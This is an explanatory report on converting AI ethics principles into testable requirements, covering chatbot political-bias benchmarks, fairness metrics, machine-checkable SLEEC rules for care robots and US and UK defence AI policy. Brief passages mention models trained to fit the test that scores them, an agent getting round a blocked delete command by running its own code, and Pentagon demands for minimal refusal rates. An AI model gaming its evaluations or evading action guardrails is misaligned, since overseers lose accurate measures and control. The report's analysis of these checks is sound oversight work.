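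Each company used its own model as the grader. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This is decent evidence of reliability, but graders can agree and still be wrong. The three models that acted as judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed closely, yet they didn't place a deliberately balanced answer at the political centre. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a difference in how GPT-5 and Claude, given the same instructions, interpreted "even-handed". GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it.

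*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for bias about international conflicts, has stronger checks. It hid the countries' names in some of the answers the judges saw, used a second judge from another model family, and compared the main judge's scores with those of two people who hadn't seen the judge's. Hiding the names made little difference.

Later tests gave conflicting results. Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, then 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October. The Stochastic Parrot covered the 99% score in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run site, but could find no pair count or grader for that run.

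*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, according to The Decoder. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI couldn't replicate the findings.

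*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, analysed about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 Swedish political issues and compared them with the parties' positions. GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts, and Grok was the outlier. OpenAI's model was therefore the most skewed in one test and among the most neutral in another. The tests differed in country, task, answer length and definition of bias, and possibly in model version, so neither result refutes the other. A contract that asks for a neutral model would have to specify the test, including the language of the prompts, because *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that neutrality varies with the prompt language.

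Users' opinions are another possible measure. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers. Some scholars reject the goal of neutrality altogether, and a better grader wouldn't settle that dispute. Schaul reports their argument that middle-ground positions are still positions and tend to benefit the stronger side.

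### What the number leaves out

A measure can narrow a concept to whatever is easy to count. Some US health systems selected patients for extra care using software that treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. In one model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

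An average can hide failures concentrated in one group of people or a few topics. A triage tool that underrates 4% of urgent cases in every language group would pass, even if all the patients it underrated were over 80. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs average nine per topic and all count equally, so a model could fail every pair on seven topics, perhaps including abortion and gun control, and still score about 95%.

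Comparing outcomes also leaves out reasons and motives. An employer who chooses on merit and one who fills quotas could have identical selection rates. Jacobs and Wallach note that the usual fairness measures omit procedural justice, which includes whether people can challenge a decision. School districts that used test-based scores to decide whether to keep teachers often gave them no way to contest the result, and equal dismissal rates across groups would not have given them one.

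Technical settings can hide trade-offs. ProPublica counted COMPAS scores above 4 as high-risk, and critics preferred a cut-off of 7. A higher cut-off wrongly labels fewer people as high-risk but misses more who will reoffend. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, so choosing the cut-off means deciding how much liberty to give up for safety. Combining several measures into one score can make such choices even harder to see. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating trustworthiness with PageRank, an algorithm that scores items by the links between them. The method is meant to reduce subjectivity, but somebody still has to choose the links, and that choice affects how much privacy counts against transparency.

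Finally, people can improve a score without improving what it stands for. When schools started to use teachers' scores for job decisions, some teachers taught to the test and some schools manipulated their results. AI developers face a similar temptation because they can train models on the property they measure. Anthropic says it both trains and evaluates Claude for even-handedness. The rise from 94% to 99% could reflect fairer answers, or answers that fit this test better. Finding out would require testing the same definition with prompts and graders that were not used in training.

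### When an imperfect measure still helps

Even a flawed measure may be better than none, because a supplier can call its system fair for years if nobody measures the results. ProPublica needed error rates to find the disparity in COMPAS. OpenAI's test showed that its models were least objective when responding to strongly charged liberal prompts, which the company could not have learned from its stated commitment to objectivity.

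This reply works best when a bad score is strong evidence of failure, even if a good score is weak evidence of success. If a triage tool underrates 9% of urgent cases in one language group and 2% in another, the hospital has a problem under almost any definition of equity. Equal rates of 2% would rule out only one kind of unfairness.

The reply fails when a flaw in the measure hides the failure it is supposed to detect. The care-selection software could have passed a fairness test based on costs by predicting them equally accurately for Black and white patients. Researchers exposed the problem by comparing the software's predictions with patients' health, which it didn't measure. If the hospitals had treated passing the cost test as proof of fairness, they would have had less reason to make that comparison than if they had measured nothing.

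## Writing ethical norms as rules a machine can check

Error rates and bias scores summarise how a system treats many people, but some requirements concern what it does on a single occasion, such as whether a care robot calls for help when its user falls. People can write these requirements as rules that state what the system must do, when and how quickly. Software can then check the rules for contradictions before anyone builds the system.

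*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users to derive such rules from principles. The paper calls them SLEEC rules because the underlying norms are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. The group lists what the system can sense and do, and picks the principles that matter in its setting. It then finds a proxy for each principle, something concrete the system can detect or do. For example, getting a user's assent can stand for respecting their autonomy. The group writes simple rules from the proxies, looks for concerns and conflicts, and adds exceptions. In adult care, the norm of dignity could lead to a rule to address people by their preferred title, or to let them make their own tea if they want to. Townsend and colleagues stress that this always takes judgement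 and people may have to revise the principles along the way.

### Triggers, time limits and exceptions

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a language for these rules. A rule names a trigger and a response, and can add a condition, a time limit and exceptions. One example is a firefighting drone that films buildings. When its camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound an alarm within 2 seconds or, failing that, go home. It must not go home for 5 minutes after sounding the alarm, because its operators may be standing there. Every prohibition needs a time limit like this, or it would disable the action permanently.

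Exceptions start with "unless", and a later exception overrides an earlier one. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Many listeners would infer that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but strictly the sentence covers only what happens when she isn't there. If she is in Rome, she might join remotely. Drafters therefore have to write down anything the system should do, or refrain from doing, in the exceptional case. In Townsend and colleagues' rule about curtains, for example, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

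### A smoke alarm and a fall

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process: list the system's capabilities, write the rules, check the rules, build them into the system, and verify that the system obeys them. A project that fails at one stage and can't fix the problem by returning to an earlier one should stop, which the paper considers a good outcome.

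Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project worked with an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona on two uses, cooking a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire. The robot therefore had to recognise a person on the floor, respond to a smoke alarm and make a call. Thinking about autonomy added another capability, checking whether the user assents to the call. The second stage produced rules that include these three:

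| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `MealTime` | `InformUser within 10 minutes` | If `userOccupied`, then `RemindLater` |
| R2 | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes` | None |
| R3 | `HumanOnFloor` | `CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` | If `not humanAssents`, then `not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` |

Each row is already close to an acceptance criterion. In R2, the measure is the time from the alarm to the call, the threshold is two minutes, and the rule applies whenever the alarm sounds.

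In the third stage, R2 and R3 turned out to conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and then a smoke alarm sounds.

| Smoke alarm | R2 requires a call by | R3 forbids a call until | Can the robot obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | No |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Minute 4 | No, because the ban includes minute 4 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Minute 4 | Yes, by calling after minute 4 and by minute 5 |

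The robot must therefore break a rule if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes in their prose but four in their rule table. With a three-minute ban, only an alarm in the first minute would cause a conflict.

Their solution is to cut the ban to one minute. If the smoke alarm sounds after the fall, the robot always has at least a minute in which it may call. The rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds first. If it sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot hasn't called yet, the robot has 30 seconds left to call, and the one-minute ban covers all of them. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this, but R2 allows it to wait.

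R3 has a worse fault. It is meant to protect the user's autonomy, but an unconscious user can't assent, so the exception applies and the robot must not call for help for four minutes. Even after that, no rule requires it to call.

The repaired rule, R3′, applies the exception only if the user does not assent and is responsive. The robot now needs a way to check whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception model to detect a reply. This small change in wording adds a component that the team must pay for and test.

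### What the checkers do

People can find these faults by reading three rules carefully, but it's much harder with the 39 rules in ALMI's full set. Researchers use two kinds of software to help.

A model checker works through the orders in which events, sensor readings and clock ticks could occur. Getir Yaman and colleagues use one to compare rules in pairs. It finds pairs that a system can't always obey together, such as the rules about the smoke alarm and the fall, and rules that are redundant given another rule.

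A satisfiability checker treats the whole rule set as one logical formula and searches for a history (a timed sequence of events and readings) that makes the formula true. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses such a checker to look for four kinds of problem. Most of the examples below come from the paper's rules for a robot that helps people dress.

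| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, every possible continuation breaks a rule | One rule requires the curtains to open within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another forbids opening them for 30 minutes |
| Redundancy | Nothing can break this rule without also breaking another | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing if a request must produce an immediate signal, and the curtains must open within 20 minutes of the signal |
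| Over-restriction | No history obeys the rules and includes something the system is supposed to do | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can't stay with the user for 30 |
| Insufficiency | Some history obeys every rule and includes something people want to prevent | Patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health |

The redundancy example involves three rules, so checking rules in pairs would miss it. For the last two problems, people must also specify which behaviour they want or fear. When the checker finds an unwanted history, it displays the events in order. When it proves that no suitable history exists, it highlights the clauses responsible, so a lawyer or ethicist can see what to change. A later version of the tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), lets people write rules, choose checks and read the diagnosis in the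 same editor.

To test the method, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems. These included ALMI, a tool for triage in emergency departments and a system for treating diseased trees. The writers reviewed their rules by hand before running the checker, which then took less than a minute per system. It found:

- 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations
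- 8 redundancies
- 2 cases of over-restriction
- 38 gaps that the writers agreed were real, and 6 that they judged spurious.

Every system had at least one real gap. Each conflict depended on particular values of two or three readings, out of at least 20 the system could take, so it's easy to see why the manual review missed them. The writers fixed most problems by adding a rule.

These results are good evidence that careful people overlook contradictions in their own rules. The evidence that the tool is easy to use is weaker, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper and there was no comparison group. The search for conflicts can also miss a clash that becomes unavoidable later if no response is blocked at the moment a rule is triggered.

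### From rules to a working robot

In the fourth stage, engineers build the rules into the robot. Calinescu and colleagues propose training it on examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, and adding guardrails that monitor events and block forbidden actions. After a fall, the guardrail they describe blocks the emergency call unless the user assents. It omits the responsiveness condition in R3′, so an engineer who built it as described would bring back the problem with unconscious users.

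Generating the guardrail from the checked rules reduces the risk of such slips. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) translate SLEEC rules into a model that runs alongside the robot. Their software monitors the situation, works out which obligation applies, and makes the robot carry it out instead of what it had planned. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising. Normally, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

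Four academics who had worked on SLEEC rules reviewed the set and disagreed about why the robot should not share a patient's data without consent. One saw this as a legal requirement, while two thought it protected autonomy. As with the hospital's triage tool, people can agree on a rule but disagree about the principle behind it.

In 750 simulated cases with random conditions, the software always chose the obligation that the rules required. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, a negligible delay for a robot with minutes to respond. The test gave the software the conditions directly, so it did not show whether a robot could recognise a tired or injured patient. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the method on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it cannot enforce the two-minute limit in R2.

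The fifth stage verifies the robot's design. Engineers draw a model of its control software in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and a model checker compares the model's possible behaviours with the rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the designers have accidentally given finishing the current task priority over emergencies. The checker returns a sequence of events that breaks R3:

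| Time after the robot detects the fall | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Minutes 0 to 3 | Continues to fetch ingredients |
| Minute 3 | Abandons the task |
| Minute 5 | Gets the user's assent and calls for help |

The design fails the acceptance test because the call comes a minute late. The result is clear, and the designers also learn which decision caused the failure.

### Conditions that come in degrees

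The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "dressed" and "highly distressed", and both descriptions have borderline cases. Driving rules can often use physical quantities, as in formulas for a safe following distance, but distress has no agreed unit. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

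For "dressed", the user decides how much each kind of clothing counts. In the example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1, and socks 0.1. The robot adds the scores, counting only one pair of socks, and treats the user as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers make 0.9, so the robot can open the curtains.

For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. Each combination of categories, such as an old person with high readings on all three vital signs, indicates low, medium or high distress, with a value of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Someone can partly fit several combinations at once, because a heart rate can be somewhat medium and somewhat high. Each combination gets a weight, w, equal to the worst of its four matches. The distress score, D, is the weighted average of the values:

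D = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The worked example gives a score of 0.635, which is above Assadi and Inverardi's threshold of 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains even if the user were undressed. But 0.635 is slightly closer to the value for medium distress than to the value for high distress. With a threshold halfway between the two, at 0.65, the curtains would stay closed.

This method lets users say what "dressed" means to them, and it treats borderline readings more sensibly than a sharp cut-off on each vital sign would. But its output is still a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the thresholds. The vital signs may also be a poor measure of distress, because a fever or a brisk walk can raise heart rate. Assadi and Inverardi illustrated the method with one case and did not test it with users.

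### What a proof covers

A proof that ALMI's design obeys R3′ covers only the model of the design, so the robot could behave differently if the model left something out. The proof also does not check the robot's perception. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, a reading is always available immediately, and nothing in a rule requires it to be accurate. If the camera misses a person lying behind the sofa, `HumanOnFloor` never occurs, and R3′ requires nothing. The four minutes start when the robot detects the fall, so a robot that takes an hour to notice could still comply. A buyer would need a separate requirement for detection, such as recognising at least 98% of staged falls within 30 seconds in a stated range of rooms and lighting.

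Proxies can fail even when perception works. ALMI's users have cognitive impairments, so a confused person might refuse help that they would normally want. The robot would follow the rule but probably wouldn't be respecting the person's autonomy. Another of the drone's rules treats an air temperature above 35°C as a sign of a nearby fire and removes the protection for bystanders' privacy. On a hot summer day, the drone could film people freely even if there were no fire.

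Nobody can show that a rule set is complete. The checker finds a gap only if somebody has described the behaviour to look for, so all 38 gaps in Feng and colleagues' study were concerns people had already thought of. R3′ probably has another gap. In Feng and colleagues' version of the language, the system reads a rule's conditions when the trigger occurs. If a user refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, R3′ doesn't require a call unless the robot registers a new fall. A new rule could cover this case, but there will be others. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and call for formal criteria for deciding when to stop adding rules.

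### Language-model agents

Calinescu and colleagues intend their process for AI agents in general, including a telehealth chatbot that adapts its tone to each user. But their worked example is a robot with a short list of events, and the method depends on having such a list.

An agent that uses a language model to operate software similarly produces discrete events, such as payments, sent emails and deleted files, which the surrounding software can detect and block. A company could write, "When the agent requests a payment above £500, ask the user, unless the user has already approved this payee." The surrounding software could enforce this rule without access to the model's reasoning, just as De Sanctis and colleagues' software works regardless of how the robot makes its plans. But the list of events would have to cover every route to the same result. An agent that can't use the delete command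 may still be able to delete a file if it can run its own code.

Rules about what an agent writes are harder to check. In the rule "When the user is distressed, respond gently", both the trigger and the response require interpretation. The company would need people or another model to judge them, and would have to validate those judgements like any other measure.

Verification against a design model covers less of a language-model agent than of a robot like ALMI. Engineers can model the software around the language model and prove that no large payment goes through without the user's approval. They have no comparable design model of how the language model chooses its words, so they can't prove that its approval request will describe the payment honestly.

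## Defence: from five ethical principles to test plans and contracts

Armed forces buy AI systems under contract and test them before use, so a vague principle eventually causes problems for contracting officers or testers. In February 2020, the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has since tried to turn these principles into test plans, contract terms and tasks for its offices.

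### Who the five principles bind

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, quotes four of the principles in full. It leaves out "equitable", although it later refers to "the other four" principles besides "responsible". This table takes its wording for "equitable" from the 2020 memorandum.

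| Principle | Operative words | Who or what they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" | People |
| Equitable | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | The department |
| Traceable | "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology | People, and the documents they rely on |
| Reliable | "explicit, well-defined uses", with safety, security and effectiveness "subject to testing and assurance" | The system's stated uses, and the department's testing |
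| Governable | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehave | The system's design |

Testing a system cannot show that an officer used judgement and care, so the guidebook treats accountability for using AI as outside the testers' job. It narrows "responsible" to whatever testers do to support the other principles. An inspector could check that a named officer signed off each deployment after receiving the test report, but not how carefully the officer read it.

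The equitable principle requires only steps, so the record of a bias review could satisfy it even if the bias remained. To require an outcome instead, a programme could specify that a rescue drone must miss no more than 5% of people in any of several skin-tone groups. Testing this would require images labelled by skin tone, and the guidebook warns that bias is especially hard to detect when the data don't identify the groups. The principle also covers only unintended bias, so somebody has to write down which differences the department intends.

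Traceability depends partly on documentation. The guidebook recommends model cards and data cards, which an inspector can check. Understanding of the system is harder to inspect, but testers can measure it by asking operators to predict what the system will do in various situations and comparing their predictions with what it does. A programme might require 45 correct predictions out of 50. The right number depends on the concept of employment (the plan for how people will use the system), because a pilot and a maintenance engineer need to understand different things.

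"Reliable" seems the easiest principle to test because it calls for explicit, well-defined uses. These are operating conditions, and a buyer can reject a system whose supplier hasn't stated them. The principle also requires safety and effectiveness to be tested, but it sets no pass mark, so each programme has to add one. Each programme also needs new measures of reliability. The traditional measure, the average time between failures, suits parts that wear out, but software doesn't wear out, and machine learning errors are unpredictable in both timing and size.

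The governable principle names a testable function, switching the system off. But "the ability to" sets no success rate, the same defect that INCOSE found in "be able to". A usable version might read, "When the operator sends the stop command, the vehicle shall halt within two seconds", with a required success rate and a list of conditions that includes radio jamming. To be 95% confident that the command works at least 99% of the time, testers would need 299 successes in a row, assuming independent and representative trials.

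The same principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences, which is much harder to test. Somebody must first define the system's intended behaviour in enough detail for a tester to recognise a departure from it. According to the guidebook, the forces using the system should do the detecting, so the test has to include an operator who may be tired, busy or bored.

### From principles to tasks

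In May 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles and set six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. One of them, requirements validation, calls for writing responsible AI into the requirements for new systems. The department's 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* then divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

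The Pathway resembles van de Poel's values hierarchy, but it ends in jobs for the department, such as developing tools and assigning staff, rather than in properties of a product, such as the floor area per hen. One of the first lines of effort to be completed had each component (a military service or defence agency) appoint people to lead its work on responsible AI. This is sensible, but an office can do it without changing any AI system. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

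The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released in 2023, deals more directly with the product. A project team uses its questions to list the principles, laws and policies that apply, along with the team's own concerns. The team then turns these into specific assessments and records whether it has dealt with each concern. The toolkit also links to software for detecting and reducing bias. This is a decent way to find out what needs testing, but each team sets its own measures and thresholds. Two teams could therefore answer the same question about reliability and hold their suppliers to very different standards.

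### What the test guidebook adds

The February 2025 guidebook, which presents the principles to testers, states that "quantifiable metrics are not well established for these principles." The department expects the principles to enter formal requirements much as cybersecurity did, and wants testers involved early enough to help word those requirements.

Under the guidebook, testers should also work out whether a programme can afford the tests, which is uncertain if one stop command takes 299 trials. Machine learning raises the cost of testing. Testers can measure an aircraft's performance at two altitudes and estimate its performance between them, but a machine learning model's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input, so good results at two test points are weak evidence about the points in between.

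For this reason, the Department of Defense recommends measuring typical and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate typical performance by sampling the expected conditions. They find the worst cases by searching for inputs that make the system fail. A contract needs a criterion for each, because the results measure different things. If a search finds 40 failures in 500 attempts, the system doesn't necessarily fail 8% of the time in normal use, because the testers were trying to pick inputs that would cause failures.

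Requirements that compare a system with people can also be ambiguous. "Detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or an average one, and to performance on a good day or over a month. According to the guidebook, human baselines vary especially widely on the kinds of tasks people give to AI.

A clear numerical target can still be the wrong one. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the supplier only for catching attacks, the supplier will train the detector with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, which raises the false alarm rate. A detector that takes one sample a minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of samples would produce about 14 false alarms a day, and soldiers would soon stop putting on their masks. The guidebook advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and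 to alert the programme manager if it doesn't match what commanders need.

Many military systems share their work with an operator, and the guidebook treats this human-machine team as something to test in its own right. Testers already have measures of people's stress and workload, and of how accurate a machine's information is. Measures of the interaction are still in development. The guidebook proposes three subjects for them: how the team members understand their situation, how they hand tasks to each other, and whether they have the resources they need, including attention. It also reproduces CDAO's advice on 13 concepts in human-systems integration, including these four:

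| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | Compare the operators' trust with the system's performance in different conditions |
| Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Emergence (unexpected behaviour from interactions) | Run exercises without a script and follow up anything surprising |
| Training quality | Assess it on representative personnel, not engineers or hand-picked crews |

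These measurement instructions do not include pass marks. CDAO notes that no off-the-shelf measure exists for emergence or for explanations of the system's reasoning.

According to the guidebook, good outcomes are not enough evidence for such a team. A drone and its operator might find the right vehicle in every trial by relying on the colour of the ground it was parked on, then fail in a country where the ground looks different. Testers therefore need records of how the system reached its decisions. The programme has to ask for those records in the contract, because a supplier may regard its training data and diagnostic tools as trade secrets.

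### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive reissued in January 2023, also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or mines. Software that only finds objects in surveillance images would probably fall outside it too, even if an officer later used the results to choose a target.

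The policy relies heavily on the word "appropriate". The Department of War's summary of the directive also requires operators to act with "appropriate care", and weapons to have demonstrated "appropriate performance" under realistic conditions. The vagueness is deliberate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2018 government white paper called the word "a flexible term" because no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. A missile defence system with seconds to react needs different arrangements from a drone that circles for hours. The word may work as policy, but testers can't use it to decide whether a system passes.

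The directive relies on reviews instead of a threshold. Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, a panel must verify several points, which the guidebook lists:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement in the planned uses.
- The weapon finishes an engagement within a time that fits the commander's intent, gets further orders or ends the engagement.
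- The design and the concept of employment take account of the risk to anyone or anything that isn't a target.
- The test plans can establish reliability under realistic conditions, including interference by an enemy, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a mistake.

A second review before fielding checks that the testing was adequate and complete. It includes a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

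The time limit is the easiest of these to convert because it already has the form of a SLEEC rule and needs only a number from the commander. An acceptance criterion could require the weapon to request new orders after 20 minutes without a target, and to end the engagement if no answer arrives within 60 seconds.

Human judgement is harder to turn into a test. The guidebook states that the directive's clause "will need to be specified as a testable hypothesis", but leaves the hypothesis to each programme. One possible hypothesis is that operators can recognise the weapon's mistakes under realistic pressure. Suppose a weapon for shooting down drones proposes 200 engagements in a trial, and 40 of them are mistakes, such as targeting a friendly aircraft. An operator who approved everything would be right 80% of the time without exercising any judgement. Testers should therefore score the 40 mistakes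 separately and might require the operator to reject at least 38 of them, while still approving most of the valid engagements in time.

This test would show whether the display, the workload and the time available leave room for judgement. It wouldn't show that 38 out of 40 is an appropriate level. A review panel would have to accept that figure, and a different panel might not. The reviews meet one of INCOSE's conditions for a verifiable requirement, because somebody has the authority to say what evidence is enough, but a supplier can't know in advance what evidence the panel will accept.

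Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process. Advocates and experts told the outlet that these changes made the policy more helpful to officials but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had copied the clause on human judgement from the 2012 version and missed a chance to clarify it. Both assessments seem right, because the revision clarified the procedure for deciding who reviews a weapon without changing the standard that reviewers apply.

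The clause may soon appear in a statute, in a stronger form. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a US Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon can satisfy the directive by allowing judgement, even if its operators never use any. Under the draft bill, the department would have to make sure that they do. Pre-fielding trials would not be enough to show this, so the department would also need to monitor real operations.

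America's allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army site, identifies three policy phrases used by Australia's coalition partners. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", which also contains the difficult word "appropriate".

The British Ministry of Defence put its wider principles into practice through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Two of them are worded more usefully for a tester than the American ones. The responsibility principle requires a project to define clearly how people will control the system, so an inspector can look for those controls in the design. The reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", whereas the American one requires only that they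 be tested. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to name a senior officer for responsible AI and project teams to assess ethical risks, but projects must set the numerical requirements themselves, as in the United States.

### "Responsible" in 2026

The Department of War (2026) changed direction in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum dated 9 January. It opens with President Trump's policy of "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance", which he justified on grounds of national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models and called for metrics of how much new AI capabilities help the mission.

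In 2020, "responsible" described how military personnel should behave, but in the 2026 strategy it describes the absence of a supplier's restrictions. In van de Poel's terms, this is a new conceptualisation of an old value. The five principles still exist, and GAO still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. A programme office that receives a requirement for "responsible AI" could therefore find two official meanings for it.

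The new meaning is easier to test. A lawyer can check whether the supplier's terms of use forbid a lawful military application, and testers can measure how often the model refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, September 2026) revealed, from documents obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is a good technical measure once somebody chooses the prompts and replaces "minimal" with a number.

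Refusal rate alone is an incomplete measure of responsibility. The strategy refers to lawful applications, but a model that helped with every request, including unlawful ones, would get a perfect score. A sensible test would set a maximum refusal rate for lawful prompts and a minimum for unlawful ones. Military lawyers would have to sort the prompts, and some requests are lawful only in circumstances that the model can't see.

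The argument for the new definition is that the law and the chain of command should determine what the armed forces do, and that a tool which declines a lawful order mid-operation is unreliable. The argument against it is that problems may go unnoticed. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on government contracts, warns that the strategy gives officials more power to waive requirements while retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the workforce that is supposed to use that power carefully.

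Both versions of the policy aim for speed. The 2022 Pathway presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation, on the theory that people adopt systems sooner if they trust them. The 2026 strategy aims to go faster by removing restrictions. These theories predict different outcomes when a system fails in use, but the department will only learn which is right if it records the failures.

GAO's survey suggests that the older policy had reached individual projects unevenly. GAO asked ten components about one AI use case each, and EconoTimes reported the answers:

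| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen, three didn't know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified them, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |

The components had made more progress with committees than with requirements, which fits the Pathway's emphasis on assigning tasks to offices. But GAO notes that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026. The question also concerned the tenets, which are largely about how the department manages AI, so a system with no matching requirement might still have had strict limits on accuracy or safety. A matching requirement might also have been too vague to test.

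Weak coordination is a more likely explanation for the answers than the 2026 strategy, which came after GAO collected them between June and August 2025. The department's Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials at four components said collaboration could have helped them with problems they faced during that time. A shortage of staff makes quick improvement unlikely. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the shortage.

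### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

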